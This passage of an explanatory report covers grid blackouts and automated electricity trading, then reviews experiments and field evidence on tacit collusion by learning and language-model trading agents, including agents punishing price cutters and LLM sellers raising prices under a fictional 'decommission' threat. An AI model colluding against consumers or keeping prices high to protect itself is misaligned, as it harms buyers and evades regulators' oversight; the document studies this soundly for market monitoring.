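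According to Ofgem, manufacturers may have programmed some small generators with settings that neither the owners nor the distribution operator knew about. Trading software plays no part in Ofgem's account, but trading agents could have the same problem, because a household that buys a battery with a built-in bidding agent would probably not know its settings either.

An earlier document from NESO, the British grid operator, had already described almost the same chain of events when the country had just over 9,000 megawatts of small generators. By 2018 it had about 25,000 megawatts. A programme to raise the threshold to 1 hertz per second (0.5 for generators that burn fuel) was already under way in 2019, and after the power cut Ofgem called for a review of its timetable and scope.

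### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

In Britain the frequency fell too low, while in Spain and Portugal the voltage rose too high, and the loss of power stations made it rise further.

The reason is reactive power, the Q in the earlier voltage formula. A power station that absorbs reactive power holds down the voltage around it. Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb it in fixed proportion to their output, so a plant that absorbed 20 units while producing 100 megawatts would absorb only 10 while producing 50. Whenever such a plant reduced its output, it also did less to hold down the voltage, regardless of how high the voltage was.

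Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final expert report, describes two bouts of oscillation in the half hour before the collapse. Operators calmed them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. Events then moved quickly:

1. From 12:32:00, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts in 48 seconds. Smaller plants lost another 208 megawatts, for reasons the investigators could not establish.
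2. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage and took 355 megawatts with it.
3. At 12:33:16, 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz.
4. Within the next two seconds, another 928 megawatts disconnected across several provinces.
5. At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and the remaining links to France failed within five seconds.

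Automatic equipment disconnected customers as designed, but this could not stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers is meant to correct a shortage of power, and reducing the load on a line tends to raise its voltage. More than 50 million people lost electricity, some in Spain for as long as 16 hours.

*Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, found no single root cause. Spain allowed voltages on its main grid close to the level at which power stations may disconnect, which left little room for error. Some plants' protection settings disconnected them too early. Rooftop solar systems made matters worse, and data from two inverter manufacturers linked the systems' disconnections to the rising voltage. Neither the transmission operator nor the distribution operators could see or control most of these systems.

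The panel blames voltage control and protection, and does not name trading software as a cause. Markets did contribute indirectly, however. ENTSO-E notes that some plants had no limits on how fast they could change output, and changed it so abruptly that the effect on voltage resembled switching grid equipment on or off. Power Magazine lists schedule changes and market signals among the reasons for such shifts in output. Neither ENTSO-E nor Power Magazine reports how much of the initial 500 megawatts had a commercial cause.

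A household agent that stops exporting when the price turns negative produces the same kind of step. If thousands of inverters also absorb reactive power in proportion to output, the price change removes their voltage support at the same moment.

In June 2025, Spain revised its rules to let wind and solar plants help control voltage, according to pv Europe. The expert panel also recommended that plants smooth out rapid changes in output, but its recommendations are voluntary. A limit on the rate of change would also suit home batteries, since a battery that takes two minutes to reach full power loses almost nothing in a 15-minute market.

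### Virginia, 2024 to 2026

At 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a transmission line in Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres. Automatic equipment reconnected the line several times, as it should, because most faults clear by themselves. This one did not, and each reconnection caused another brief drop in voltage. The voltage dropped six times in 82 seconds, never for longer than 66 milliseconds, according to NERC's *Incident Review*.

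The data centres had batteries that took over when the voltage dropped. Many also had software that counted the drops and, typically after three within a minute, moved the whole site to backup power until someone switched it back by hand. At the third drop, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. The total loss of demand was about 1,500 megawatts.

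The grid handled the disturbance well. Frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz, and operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that normally supports it. The cause was an unplanned interaction between two automatic systems, one that kept restoring the line and another that counted how often the line failed. Each was reasonable, and testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem. Trading software was not involved, but separate tests of a bidding agent and the inverter it controls could miss a similar problem.

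NERC asked grid companies to consider sensitive loads when they set up automatic reconnection, and to agree with large customers on how quickly those customers may return to the grid. Another NERC review, *Incident Review* (2026), describes similar behaviour at cryptocurrency mines.

PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, reports that about 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid again in February 2025, and about 3,800 on 22 July 2026. The July 2026 event is a clearer case of one disconnection causing the next. A line failed at 7:56 a.m., and data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to disconnect. The net loss was smaller than the sum of the two disconnections. PJM brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes.

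Six days earlier, FERC had ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for such loads. The first set is due by the end of 2026, but PJM does not expect rules on staying connected through a disturbance until 2027.

### The turn of the hour

All these events began with a fault or an abnormal voltage, or would have begun with an abnormal frequency. In Europe, trading itself also causes a daily disturbance.

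Electricity markets sell power in blocks, traditionally of one hour. Demand changes smoothly, but a power station that follows its sales changes output in steps. If demand falls steadily by 6,000 megawatts an hour in the evening and power stations produce each hour's average demand, they produce 3,000 megawatts too much at the end of one hour and 3,000 too little at the start of the next. Frequency therefore rises just before the hour and drops just after it. The pattern reverses in the morning, when demand grows.

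In practice, power stations spread the change over several minutes, so the jump is smaller than in the example, but it still uses reserves that the grid may need for something else. On 10 January 2019, shortly after 9 p.m., the usual evening dip in frequency coincided with a faulty measurement on lines between Germany and Austria. The frequency across continental Europe fell to about 49.8 hertz, and France disconnected at least 1,500 megawatts of industrial load under contracts that allowed this.

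A smaller step may have occurred on the day of the Iberian blackout. EPRI (2025), a research institute for the power industry, suggested that a frequency change of 0.05 hertz at 12:30, three minutes before the collapse, might be an effect of the market interval. Europe's fastest reserve delivers its full 3,000 megawatts when frequency is off by 0.2 hertz, so a deviation of 0.05 hertz would activate about a quarter of it. Nothing in the panel's briefing links the blackout to this step.

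Europe's day-ahead market moved from one-hour to 15-minute blocks in October 2025. In the example, this cuts the imbalance on each side of a schedule change from 3,000 megawatts to 750, because demand has less time to drift from the average. Shorter blocks help less with batteries, because a home battery that switches from charging at 5 kilowatts to discharging at 5 kilowatts still makes a 10-kilowatt step, and it can now do so four times as often.

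These deviations are the closest observed link between trading and grid stress, but they come from schedules and would occur even if people wrote every bid by hand.

### How far the analogy goes

The previous section described how a price spike could lead to a wide power cut. Most of the later steps in that sequence now have a recorded counterpart. Rooftop inverters in Spain disconnected as voltage rose. Small generators in Britain disconnected within about a second, and the frequency then fell far enough to cut off customers. In Virginia, the disconnection of some data centres caused others to disconnect. Only the first step, in which enough household batteries respond to a price to start the rest, has no counterpart in these investigations. The closest recorded behaviour is the new night-time peak in the British battery experiment described earlier.

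The investigations are weak evidence that trading agents have never contributed, because investigators had little data on small devices. In Britain, distribution operators did not monitor small generators in real time, and the grid operator could not explain a further change equal to 100 megawatts during the half minute of low frequency. In Spain, the loss of 208 megawatts from smaller plants remains unexplained. A change the size of the British one could have come from 20,000 home batteries that each stopped discharging 5 kilowatts in response to a price signal, and the published record would look much the same. Nothing suggests that this happened, but it would be easier to rule out if agents logged when and why they changed a device's output.

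Other differences favour trading agents. A protection setting has to act within a fraction of a second, whereas an agent that responds to a 15-minute price can wait a random minute or two with little loss. Operators can also prepare for a price change because, unlike a lightning strike, it happens at a known time. Finally, a dangerous protection setting can go unnoticed for years, until the grid frequency reaches it. Agents trade every day, so any tendency to switch together should show up while there are still few of them, provided somebody measures it, though a flaw that appears only at an extreme price could stay hidden.

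Devices that ignore prices can also be unsafe. According to SMARD, a German electricity-data site, small solar systems can destabilise the grid's frequency because they keep feeding in power regardless of demand. An agent that cuts exports when power is abundant would reduce that risk, if it did so gradually and not in the same second as its neighbours.

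## Experiments with learning agents in simulated markets

The thermostats and generators in the field trials bid by formula, so they could not discover new ways to make money, as a learning agent can. If a learning agent's only instruction is to maximise profit, it may find that it earns more when it and its competitors all keep prices high. Economists call this tacit collusion, meaning coordination among competitors that raises prices or profits without an explicit agreement.

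Much of the worry that software might learn to collude goes back to an experiment that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) described in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market, usually two at a time. Each program used Q-learning, which means it kept a table of estimates of how much each price would earn in each situation and, after every round, corrected the entry for the price it had just tried. The programs could not communicate and started with no information about the market. Their prices typically settled well above the competitive price and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. If one program cut its price, the other did too, and then both gradually returned to the old level.

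Calvano and colleagues called the high prices in their simulation collusion because the programs punished price cuts, and warned that high prices alone don't prove collusion. In an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, programs with no memory restricted their output even more than programs with memory. A program that cannot remember a price cut cannot punish it, so those programs may have failed to learn how to compete. A firm would soon replace software with that fault, but it has no commercial reason to replace software that keeps prices high by colluding.

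### Four generators on a small grid

In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) looked for the same behaviour among four generators on a simulated grid with seven connection points. In each round, an agent chooses one number, which sets how steeply its asking price rises above its true cost as it produces more. It then sees its own output, its own profit and the price at every connection point, but not the other agents' bids. The agents weigh future profit as well as current profit, counting a euro earned 100 rounds later as about 37 cents today.

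The agents trained in 18 settings that combined three levels of demand, three degrees of difference in the generators' costs, and a grid with or without line limits. Each setting ran for 100,000 rounds, equivalent to almost three years of trading in a market that clears every 15 minutes.

Prices were generally only modestly above the competitive level when there was no limit on how much power the lines could carry, but much higher when there was, especially when demand was high and the generators' costs were similar. The four generators could produce 157 megawatts in total, and demand never exceeded 96 megawatts, so any three of them could have supplied everyone if the lines had been able to carry the power.

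A high price alone does not show that generators are colluding. Suppose a town needs 15 megawatts and the line into it can carry only 10. The only generator in town has to supply the other 5, so it can ask for almost any price up to the legal cap, whatever its competitors do. In a second town, two generators could each meet the whole demand, but both ask for three times their cost because each expects the other to retaliate if it cuts its price. Both towns may pay €60 for electricity that costs €20 to produce. A bigger line would lower the price in the first town but not in the second.

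### Three tests for tacit collusion

To tell these cases apart, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou applied three tests to three of the 18 settings, all with line limits. They chose settings in which prices were fairly stable, the agents were not simply bidding the maximum, and at least one agent could have immediately earned more by changing its bid.

To test whether trained agents punish a deviator, researchers take control of one agent and make it bid for the highest immediate profit, given the others' latest bids. Collusion is more likely if the others then lower their bids, wipe out the deviator's gain, and later return to their old bids.

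To test whether collusion depends on memory and foresight, the researchers retrain the agents with very little record of past rounds and almost no weight on future profits. An agent can punish a deviation only if it has a record of it, and punishment is worthwhile only if the agent gives weight to later profits. Collusion should therefore be harder to learn, and prices should fall.

The agents take turns switching to whichever bid earns the most immediately. If agents that switch early gain at first but end up earning less than they did before switching, their earlier restraint was profitable in the long run.

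| Setting | Response to a deviator | With little memory or foresight | When agents deviate in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | All three rivals cut their bids, then returned | Punishment disappeared | Early gains, then mostly lower profits |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Two of three rivals cut their bids, then returned | Punishment disappeared | Early gains, then lower profits for all |
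| Medium demand, large cost differences | No clear response, and the deviator kept its gain | Still no punishment | No such pattern |

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that the results in both low-demand settings are consistent with tacit collusion. They attribute the high price in the medium-demand setting to market power from the grid's limits.

The memory test is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Removing the agents' memory should have lowered their bids, but the direction of the change varied between agents. Grid limits therefore probably explain much of the high price in the low-demand settings too, as the researchers acknowledge. Punishment did disappear, but an agent can hardly punish what it does not remember. The other two tests are more convincing because their design does not force the result.

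Two features of the experiment make it hard to estimate how common such behaviour would be. The researchers chose the most suspicious settings, so two out of three is not an estimate of frequency. Also, while the agents were learning, the software that scored their choices could use information about the whole market, which rival companies would not normally share. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou describe their results as an alarm bell, which seems about right.

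An agent that passes up an easy profit may also be badly trained. In *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework*, Xu, Jing and Pan (2026) criticize most simulations of this kind for not including a measure of how far the outcome is from a Nash equilibrium, where no trader can gain by changing only its own bid. They also show that common ways of turning an agent's output into a valid bid can distort learning, so that bids appear to settle when they have not. To check their own market, they froze all the agents except one and trained that one to exploit the rest, which increased its profit by at most 1.27%. That result rules out large missed opportunities, but a market at equilibrium can still have high prices if the grid gives a seller local market power.

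### Twenty traders using one language model

The experiment by Lotfi and colleagues is much closer to peer-to-peer trading. Ten buyers and ten sellers took part in a double auction once per simulated day for 100 days, all using GPT-5 mini, a small language model from OpenAI. Each agent received the short prompt described earlier, which asked it to recommend a price that would maximise its surplus over future rounds and did not mention cooperation.

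A buyer who found no seller paid the utility 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a seller who found no buyer received 10. The auction price started at about 14 cents, climbed to about 18, and was still rising when the simulation ended. The amount traded stayed high, so the increase mainly moved money from buyers to sellers. A buyer's saving fell from about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour to about 2, and a seller's gain rose from about 4 cents to about 8. When all the agents instead used a simple rule that favoured the prices with the best average reward, the price settled near 16.5 cents after about 40 rounds.

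Lotfi and colleagues attribute the climb to the buyers' outside option. A buyer who misses a trade pays 20 cents, so buyers keep bidding high. Sellers find that their asks still succeed and ask for slightly more the next time.

This explains how the price could rise, but not why it rose instead of falling. Sellers have an equally poor outside option, since a seller who misses a trade gets only 10 cents. At a price of 18, a failed trade costs the seller 8 cents and the buyer only 2, so sellers should be more cautious. The model may play the two roles differently. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026), a later small OpenAI model usually lowered its asking price by one cent at a time as a seller, but often raised its bid by more than 25 cents as a buyer. But average prices in that experiment drifted down over the rounds, so the difference between the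 roles can't be the whole explanation.

Lotfi and colleagues compare the result with a theoretical equilibrium of 15 cents, halfway between the two tariffs. But supply and demand were equal in their market, so any price between 10 and 20 cents would have cleared it. If everyone names 18, a buyer who bids 17 or a seller who asks 19 loses the trade, so 18 cents is also a Nash equilibrium. The experiment is good evidence that agents with identical software can divide the gains very unequally, but without a test for punishment it is weak evidence of collusion.

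The harm would also be limited. A household that buys 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year from its neighbours would pay $60 more a year at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour than at 15, and it could always buy from the utility at 20 cents. By contrast, the generators in Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's study could charge up to €4 per kilowatt-hour, and their customers had no other supplier.

### Language models in other auctions

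Struski and colleagues used language models to repeat a 1962 experiment in which human traders in a double auction quickly found the equilibrium price. They gave 11 buyers and 11 sellers different private limits, so that six trades at about $2.00 would produce the largest total gain. In the fifth round, the human traders averaged $2.03, and the three language models averaged $1.82, $2.13 and $2.24. The model that averaged $1.82 completed only about three trades per round over the whole experiment. Its agents kept improving their offers by a cent and ran out of time. If language models miss the equilibrium even when they are not colluding, a price above it is poor evidence of collusion. In a local electricity market, missed trades would mean more solar power sold to the utility at the low tariff.

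Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, used language models as five buyers and five sellers of metal. When sellers could not message each other, their asking prices after the first ten rounds were no higher than $90, the assumed competitive level. When they could, they asked for more, and the average trade price was $90.52. The average rose to $96.26 when the researchers also added a note from a fictional chief executive, who threatened to "decommission" sellers that failed to keep healthy margins. Adding a warning that a regulator was watching barely reduced it. Because there were equal numbers of buyers and sellers, many prices could have cleared this market, as in the electricity auction, so the change between conditions is more informative than the distance from $90.

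Ordinary wording in an agent's instructions can also affect prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), pairs of selling agents told to maximise long-run profit quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Prices were lower, but still above that level, when the prompt mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. An agent set a higher price when the researchers inserted a thought about avoiding price wars into its notes. They found similar behaviour in auctions and with the newer GPT-5.2. Electricity prices might therefore depend on whether households tell their agents to "think long term" or to "sell as much as possible".

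### Would high prices last outside the laboratory?

The best-known objection is that learning takes too long. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about a million rounds to learn to collude, but that a more advanced class of algorithms can sometimes do so in about 50,000. Language models already have general knowledge of markets and need far less time. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two patient language-model sellers agreed on a high price after an average of 195 rounds.

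| Result | Rounds | Time in a 15-minute market |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models reach a stable high price (Keppo and colleagues) | 195 | 2 days |
| Faster learning algorithms collude in some runs (*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*) | 50,000 | 17 months |
| Q-learning programs collude (Calvano and colleagues) | 1 million | 29 years |

Slow learning can also delay competition. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested standard learning programs in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most pairs eventually settled near the competitive price, but pairs that learned only from their own profits typically took about 600,000 rounds. At one round every 15 minutes, that is 17 years, longer than many home batteries last. Xu and Zhao (2024) similarly conclude in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* that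 high prices set by Q-learning programs without memory should eventually break down, but that this may take an extremely long time.

Other sceptics argue that the collusion comes from quirks of Q-learning. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that programs do not collude if they keep trying random prices often enough, and finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning for pricing. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) suggests that more experimentation would probably also have broken the collusion in an earlier electricity-market model with three firms. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites research in which collusion disappeared once the programs updated their estimates for every price, including those they had not charged.

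Such updates require information about what rivals did, which a platform could provide by publishing every bid. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, two learners that used this information reached competitive prices within 10,000 rounds, or about 100 days. But language models that set a price every round and had access to their rivals' past prices kept prices high. Language models that received summaries of their own profits, and revised their strategy only every 25 or 50 rounds, moved towards the competitive price. Publishing bids could therefore make one kind of agent more competitive and another less so.

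According to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), collusion in simulations depends on programs changing their prices at the same moment and seeing their rivals' current prices exactly. Shops rarely meet the first condition, but a local electricity auction does, because all bids for an interval clear together. Whether agents can see each other's bids depends on the platform.

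Collusion may also break down when conditions change. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) trained Q-learning programs in one market and then moved them to another with different conditions or rivals. The collusion disappeared and did not return with further learning. But it could persist if the programs had access only to their own past prices, because they learned simpler strategies that depended less on a particular rival.

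Language models seem to cope with change better than simple learners do. Lotfi and colleagues mixed random bidders, simple learners and language models in equal numbers and raised both utility tariffs by 7 cents. The simple learners then did worse than the random bidders, because they still favoured the old prices. For example, a buyer that had learned to bid 16.5 cents was offering less than the 17 cents a seller could get from the utility. The language models, whose prompts included the new tariffs, performed about as well as before. The published results for this mixture cover only trades and surplus, so they do not show whether prices would have kept climbing.

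### More sellers and different software

Keppo and colleagues use a simple model of two sellers to show when a high price can last. A seller must value the next round's profit at no less than this fraction of the current round's:

(D − H) / (D − H + s(H − C))

If an agent earns 20 cents when both keep the price high, 34 when it undercuts a rival that does, and 8 in a price war, the high price can last only if agents value the next round's profit at a large enough fraction of this round's. That fraction is 0.54 when the rival always notices a price cut and 0.82 when it notices one in four. An agent that trades every 15 minutes has little reason to discount the next round. If it values the next round's profit at 0.99 of this round's, the high price can last even when rivals notice only one cut in 50. The model assumes that a price war never ends, which makes punishment harsher than it would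 be in practice.

In the experiments, most differences between sellers brought prices closer to the competitive level. Two patient language models kept prices 22% above that level. This gap fell to 10% when one seller optimized only for the current round, and to 7% when only one had access to its rival's past prices. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program reduced it to between 2% and 8%. Pairing a large version of the model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

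Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, found less reason to rely on a variety of models to prevent collusion. Lee ran markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies. Sellers in markets with only Claude or only Gemini captured 79% and 72% of the extra profit available to a monopoly. DeepSeek sellers captured 24%, and GPT sellers captured none because their prices drifted too high. Mixed markets were no less collusive on average than markets with one model, although the market with one seller of each kind was less collusive. Adding Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, tended to raise the other sellers' prices. Gemini then earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced just below it, so a regulator that looked only for the highest profits could miss the seller that had raised prices.

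A new competitor does not necessarily bring prices down to the competitive level. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) considers a seller that enters a market where the existing seller uses a learning algorithm that reaches competitive prices against a copy of itself. If the new seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, prices inevitably end up above the competitive level. This can happen even if the new seller uses a fixed strategy that never reacts to its rival. Neither seller needs to threaten the other, so a test that looks for punishment would not detect the problem.

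### From a few sellers to thousands of households

Having more sellers seems to reduce collusion. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* likewise found that language models colluded in small auctions and returned to competition as the number of bidders grew. If this pattern continued, collusion would be a small risk in a market with thousands of households.

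However, a market with many households can still have few sellers. Suppose 5,000 homes share a platform, and 100 of them are on a street served by one transformer. When that transformer is at capacity, a trade can relieve it only if the seller is on that street. Perhaps four homes there have a charged battery, so the market has four sellers for that hour. An experiment with thousands of bidders and no network limits would miss this. So would one that models the grid but has only four large power stations, because households differ from power stations in their devices, costs and reasons for trading.

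Shared control also reduces the number of independent sellers. If three aggregators bid for all 5,000 homes, each can raise its total income by holding some batteries back, without coordinating with the others. Brock and colleagues found this ordinary market power in their simulated wholesale market, where storage earned more at society's expense when fewer companies owned it. They point out that a grid operator can compare a power station's bid with its fuel cost, whereas a battery's cost depends on what its energy could earn later. An operator therefore cannot easily tell a cautious battery owner from one that is withholding energy. Brock and colleagues expect large aggregators of household devices to be even harder to regulate.

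Five thousand agents that all run the same language model are a different case. They have separate owners and profits, but they may respond to a price in nearly the same way. None of these experiments shows whether such a market behaves like one with thousands of sellers or like one with very few. Language models are slow to test at that scale, since a full 1,000-round run with two to five sellers took Keppo and colleagues two to three days.

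The experiments also leave out most of what changes in a real neighbourhood. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou kept demand and costs fixed within each setting, which makes a rival's deviation easier to recognise than it would be when cloud cover and car charging vary. The sellers simulated by Lotfi and colleagues had solar power but no storage, so they could not save energy for a better price. An agent with a battery could learn to do that at six in the evening, when the distribution operator is counting on the battery to relieve a transformer. The transformer would then stay overloaded while the price rose.

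## Manipulation and coordination found in operating markets

Every evening, the owners of large batteries in Australia's wholesale electricity market choose between selling their stored energy at once and holding some back, which keeps the price up for other sellers. Using real bids, Eschenbaum (2026) found in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* that battery owners hold energy back at their own expense when this benefits competitors whose bidding software comes from the same supplier.

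### The spread of automated trading

Automated systems' share of the volume traded on EPEX, one of Europe's largest power exchanges, rose from 44% in 2020 to 70% in 2024, according to the *REMIT Quarterly* (2026) from ACER, the EU agency that coordinates national energy regulators. Traders submit, change and cancel more orders per trade than they did ten years ago. Only 671 of the 21,169 companies on the EU's register of energy traders have declared using algorithms. ACER contrasts this low number with the extensive use its own analysts see, though a few large firms could account for most of the automated volume.

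In its *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026), the Australian Energy Regulator reports that traders changed their bids 5.4 million times in 2020 and 73 million times in 2025, when they made about 200,000 changes a day. The regulator found no sustained market power across the market as a whole, and thinks that faster changes may make prices more efficient. It also warns of manipulation and collusion, and says the volume of data is a significant challenge for monitoring.

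Changing bids often is poor evidence of abuse, because a battery's position changes every few minutes. In the clearest recent price rise that the Australian Energy Regulator describes, coal plants drove up prices between May and August 2024 by changing their bids for commercial reasons. In May, this triggered a week of capped prices in New South Wales.

### Australian batteries with the same software

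The Australian market clears every five minutes in each of its regions. A battery offers its power in up to ten price bands. Its owner must set the prices by 12:30 p.m. the day before, but can move megawatts between bands until shortly before each clearing. An owner who does not want to sell yet moves the megawatts into a high-priced band. Software makes most of these moves, within limits the owner sets on matters such as risk and battery wear.

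Eschenbaum used public documents to identify who supplied the software for 42 of the 52 batteries in the study, which covers April 2025 to February 2026. There were 11 suppliers, but two products, Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic, ran about two-thirds of the capacity.

Batteries in the same region tended to change their bids at the same moments if they shared a supplier. The correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.35 after July 2025, when the market operator began publishing how full each region's batteries were. For batteries in the same region with different suppliers, it stayed at about 0.04. The new data also seem to have improved the bids. The share of sampled cases in which a battery missed more than a dollar of profit in the energy market fell from 21.7% to 8.8%.

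None of this proves coordination, because two batteries whose software uses the same price forecast will raise their bids together even if the software maximises each owner's profit separately. Eschenbaum therefore needed a test that distinguishes bids that are merely similar from bids that protect someone else's profit.

### Clearing the market again

For each battery and five-minute interval in the sample, the test works like this:

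1. Estimate what the battery's stored energy would be worth later.
2. Take 10%, 25% or 50% of the power parked just above the clearing price and move it down to the band where the market cleared.
3. Clear the market again with every other bid unchanged, using an open-source copy of the market operator's software.
4. Compare the owner's gain with the losses of other firms' batteries that use the same supplier.

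Suppose a battery is selling 60 megawatts at $150 per megawatt-hour and offering another 20 megawatts at a price too high to sell. Its owner could sell that extra energy later for $120 per megawatt-hour, or sell it now, which would lower the market price to $148. Over an hour, selling now would earn the owner 20 × (148 − 120) = $560 more on the extra 20 megawatts and lose 60 × 2 = $120 on the original 60. The net gain is $440, so an owner interested only in its own profit should sell now.

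Suppose that other firms using the same software are selling 300 megawatts. The lower price would cost them 300 × 2 = $600. If the software weights their profit equally with the owner's, the total change in profit is 440 − 600 = −$160, so holding back is more profitable overall.

Eschenbaum calls this weight λ (lambda). When λ is 0, only the owner's profit counts, and when it is 1, the batteries bid as if one firm owned them all. In the example, any λ above 440/600, or about 0.73, would explain why the battery held back. Eschenbaum repeated the comparison for 49,481 altered bids from between 4 and 10 p.m. and looked for the λ that left the least missed profit unexplained.

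For both Tesla's and Fluence's software, the estimate was at least 0.75, and mostly 1, when the supplier ran between roughly 30% and 70% of the relevant battery capacity. Relevant capacity is the battery power offered within one price band of the clearing price, excluding competing gas and hydro plants. Below 30%, the test showed no sign that batteries protected each other. Above 70%, there were too few cases to study because one owner usually held most of the supplier's capacity.

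The 30% threshold is not necessarily safe. When a supplier has few batteries near the clearing price, an extra sale costs its other customers little, so even software that counted their losses in full would seldom withhold the sale. If the other firms in the example were selling only 100 megawatts, they would lose $200, less than the owner's gain of $440. Eschenbaum argues that the sample below 30% is large enough to reveal an effect as big as the one above it, but a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed.

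### How strong the evidence is

Because a lower price hurts every battery that is selling, Eschenbaum checked whether protecting other groups of competitors could explain the missed profits equally well. The check replaced the real group of same-supplier competitors with batteries that used other software, matched in number and capacity. None of 500 such placebo groups explained the bids as well as the real group did. This is the most persuasive part of the study because it ties the result to the software supplier and not just to being a battery in a tight market.

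Hindsight also does not seem to explain the result. The effect is strongest in bids changed within 15 minutes of the clearing, when forecasts are accurate, and disappears in bids submitted more than an hour ahead.

Hidden costs are harder to dismiss. An owner might hold back because of battery wear or a private contract that is not in the study's data. Eschenbaum calculated how large a constant cost would have to be to explain the bids, and compared it with $11 per megawatt-hour, the largest change in the estimated value of stored energy when the calculation method changed. For Tesla's software, the cost would have to be at least $16, and in two of the four ranges of market share no constant cost would explain the bids. For Fluence's, a cost of $8 would explain the result where the supplier ran 30–40% of the capacity, and about $11 would explain it in another range. The paper's conclusion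 nevertheless states that every range passes this check.

A forecasting error shared by one supplier's customers could also explain the result. If the software overestimated the price at 8 p.m., all the batteries using it would hold back too much at 6 p.m., even if it was not designed to make them protect one another. The constant-cost check does not cover such an error because it would vary from evening to evening, and the placebo batteries would not reveal it because they use other software. The test examines bids, so it cannot show what the software is designed to maximise.

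The estimated harm is modest. Selling the power that batteries held back would have lowered the regional price by an average of $2.70 per megawatt-hour, with a median of $1.28. Eschenbaum estimates that this costs consumers 5.5 million Australian dollars a year, or about 50 cents for each of the market's roughly ten million customers. Batteries using Tesla's software account for $3.1 million of the total, and those using Fluence's account for $2.4 million. The estimate changes one battery's bid at a time, so the cost could be higher when several batteries hold back power together. The cost will also grow as more batteries are installed if the two suppliers keep their market shares.

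### The suppliers and the regulators

Fluence and Tesla had both rejected such concerns in submissions to an Australian government consultation in January 2026, seven months before the study appeared. Fluence (2026) wrote that algorithmic collusion was not occurring in the market and was unlikely to occur. It said that its software optimises bids within fixed rules, unlike the learning programs in academic experiments, and that human traders choose the price bands and can override any bid. Tesla (2026) wrote that its system "cannot independently deviate or coordinate with others without explicit human input".

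Software can produce Eschenbaum's result without learning. An ordinary optimiser would do so if its calculations included the profits of all the supplier's customers, whether by design or by mistake. Fluence's point about learning programs is reasonable, but it is about a different concern.

The role of human traders matters more. Eschenbaum assumes that owners rarely override the software because the calculations are so complex, but does not measure how often they do. Fluence says that people were clearly in control on several days of very high prices in June 2025. Eschenbaum excluded six days of extreme prices, most of them in that month, so the results are little evidence of what happened when human traders were most active.

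Both companies also point out that more firms now own batteries, which normally makes a market more competitive. But Eschenbaum found that battery capacity in Queensland and Victoria was more than twice as concentrated by software supplier as by owner. New owners add less competition than their number suggests if they all rent the same bidding software.

Tesla offered to help with independent checks that its software bids separately for each battery. An inspector with access to the code could see whose profits the software includes when it calculates each bid, which would settle the question better than another study of bids.

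In its August 2026 guidance, *Automated bidding and utilisation of third party services*, the AER suggests which records to keep for automated bids. These include the inputs, decision logic and output for each changed bid, according to the law firm K&L Gates in *Electricity Market Participants on Notice* (2026). Battery owners remain responsible for what their software submits. The suggestions are not yet binding, because the AER has delayed revising the guideline that would make them so.

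Such records would help explain a strange bid, but one owner's records may look normal even if the supplier's software protects a group of customers. Detecting this requires a comparison across owners. Staff at the Australian Energy Market Commission, which writes the market's rules, warned that detecting algorithmic collusion may be prohibitively expensive. Eschenbaum's study suggests that a regulator could at least screen for collusion using public bidding data, provided it knows which supplier's software made each bid.

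### Bots that slowed a Spanish exchange

In 2024, Spain's regulator, the CNMC, sanctioned three companies, Neuro Energía y Gestión, Gesternova and Axpo Iberia, for manipulating the country's continuous intraday market, where traders buy and sell power until shortly before delivery and the exchange, OMIE, matches orders as they arrive. The manipulation did not depend on shared software or subtle bidding.

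According to ACER, the companies used bots to send large numbers of orders, most of which were allegedly not genuine and did not meet the exchange's minimum requirements. The exchange's computers still had to process them, which affected how the system formed its queue. ACER says the aim was to get the companies' genuine sell orders to the front, so that they would match the most profitable offers to buy when more capacity on the power lines to France became available. The decisions were open to appeal.

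Gesternova and Axpo Iberia's breaches lasted from the end of September to the end of December 2022, and Neuro Energía's from August 2022 to March 2023. OMIE had noticed disruptive activity earlier and introduced monitoring and controls for bots in April 2022, but these breaches came afterwards. From 4 March 2023, new market rules approved by the CNMC ranked the queue by price instead of time of arrival, which removed the reward for being first that monitoring had left in place.

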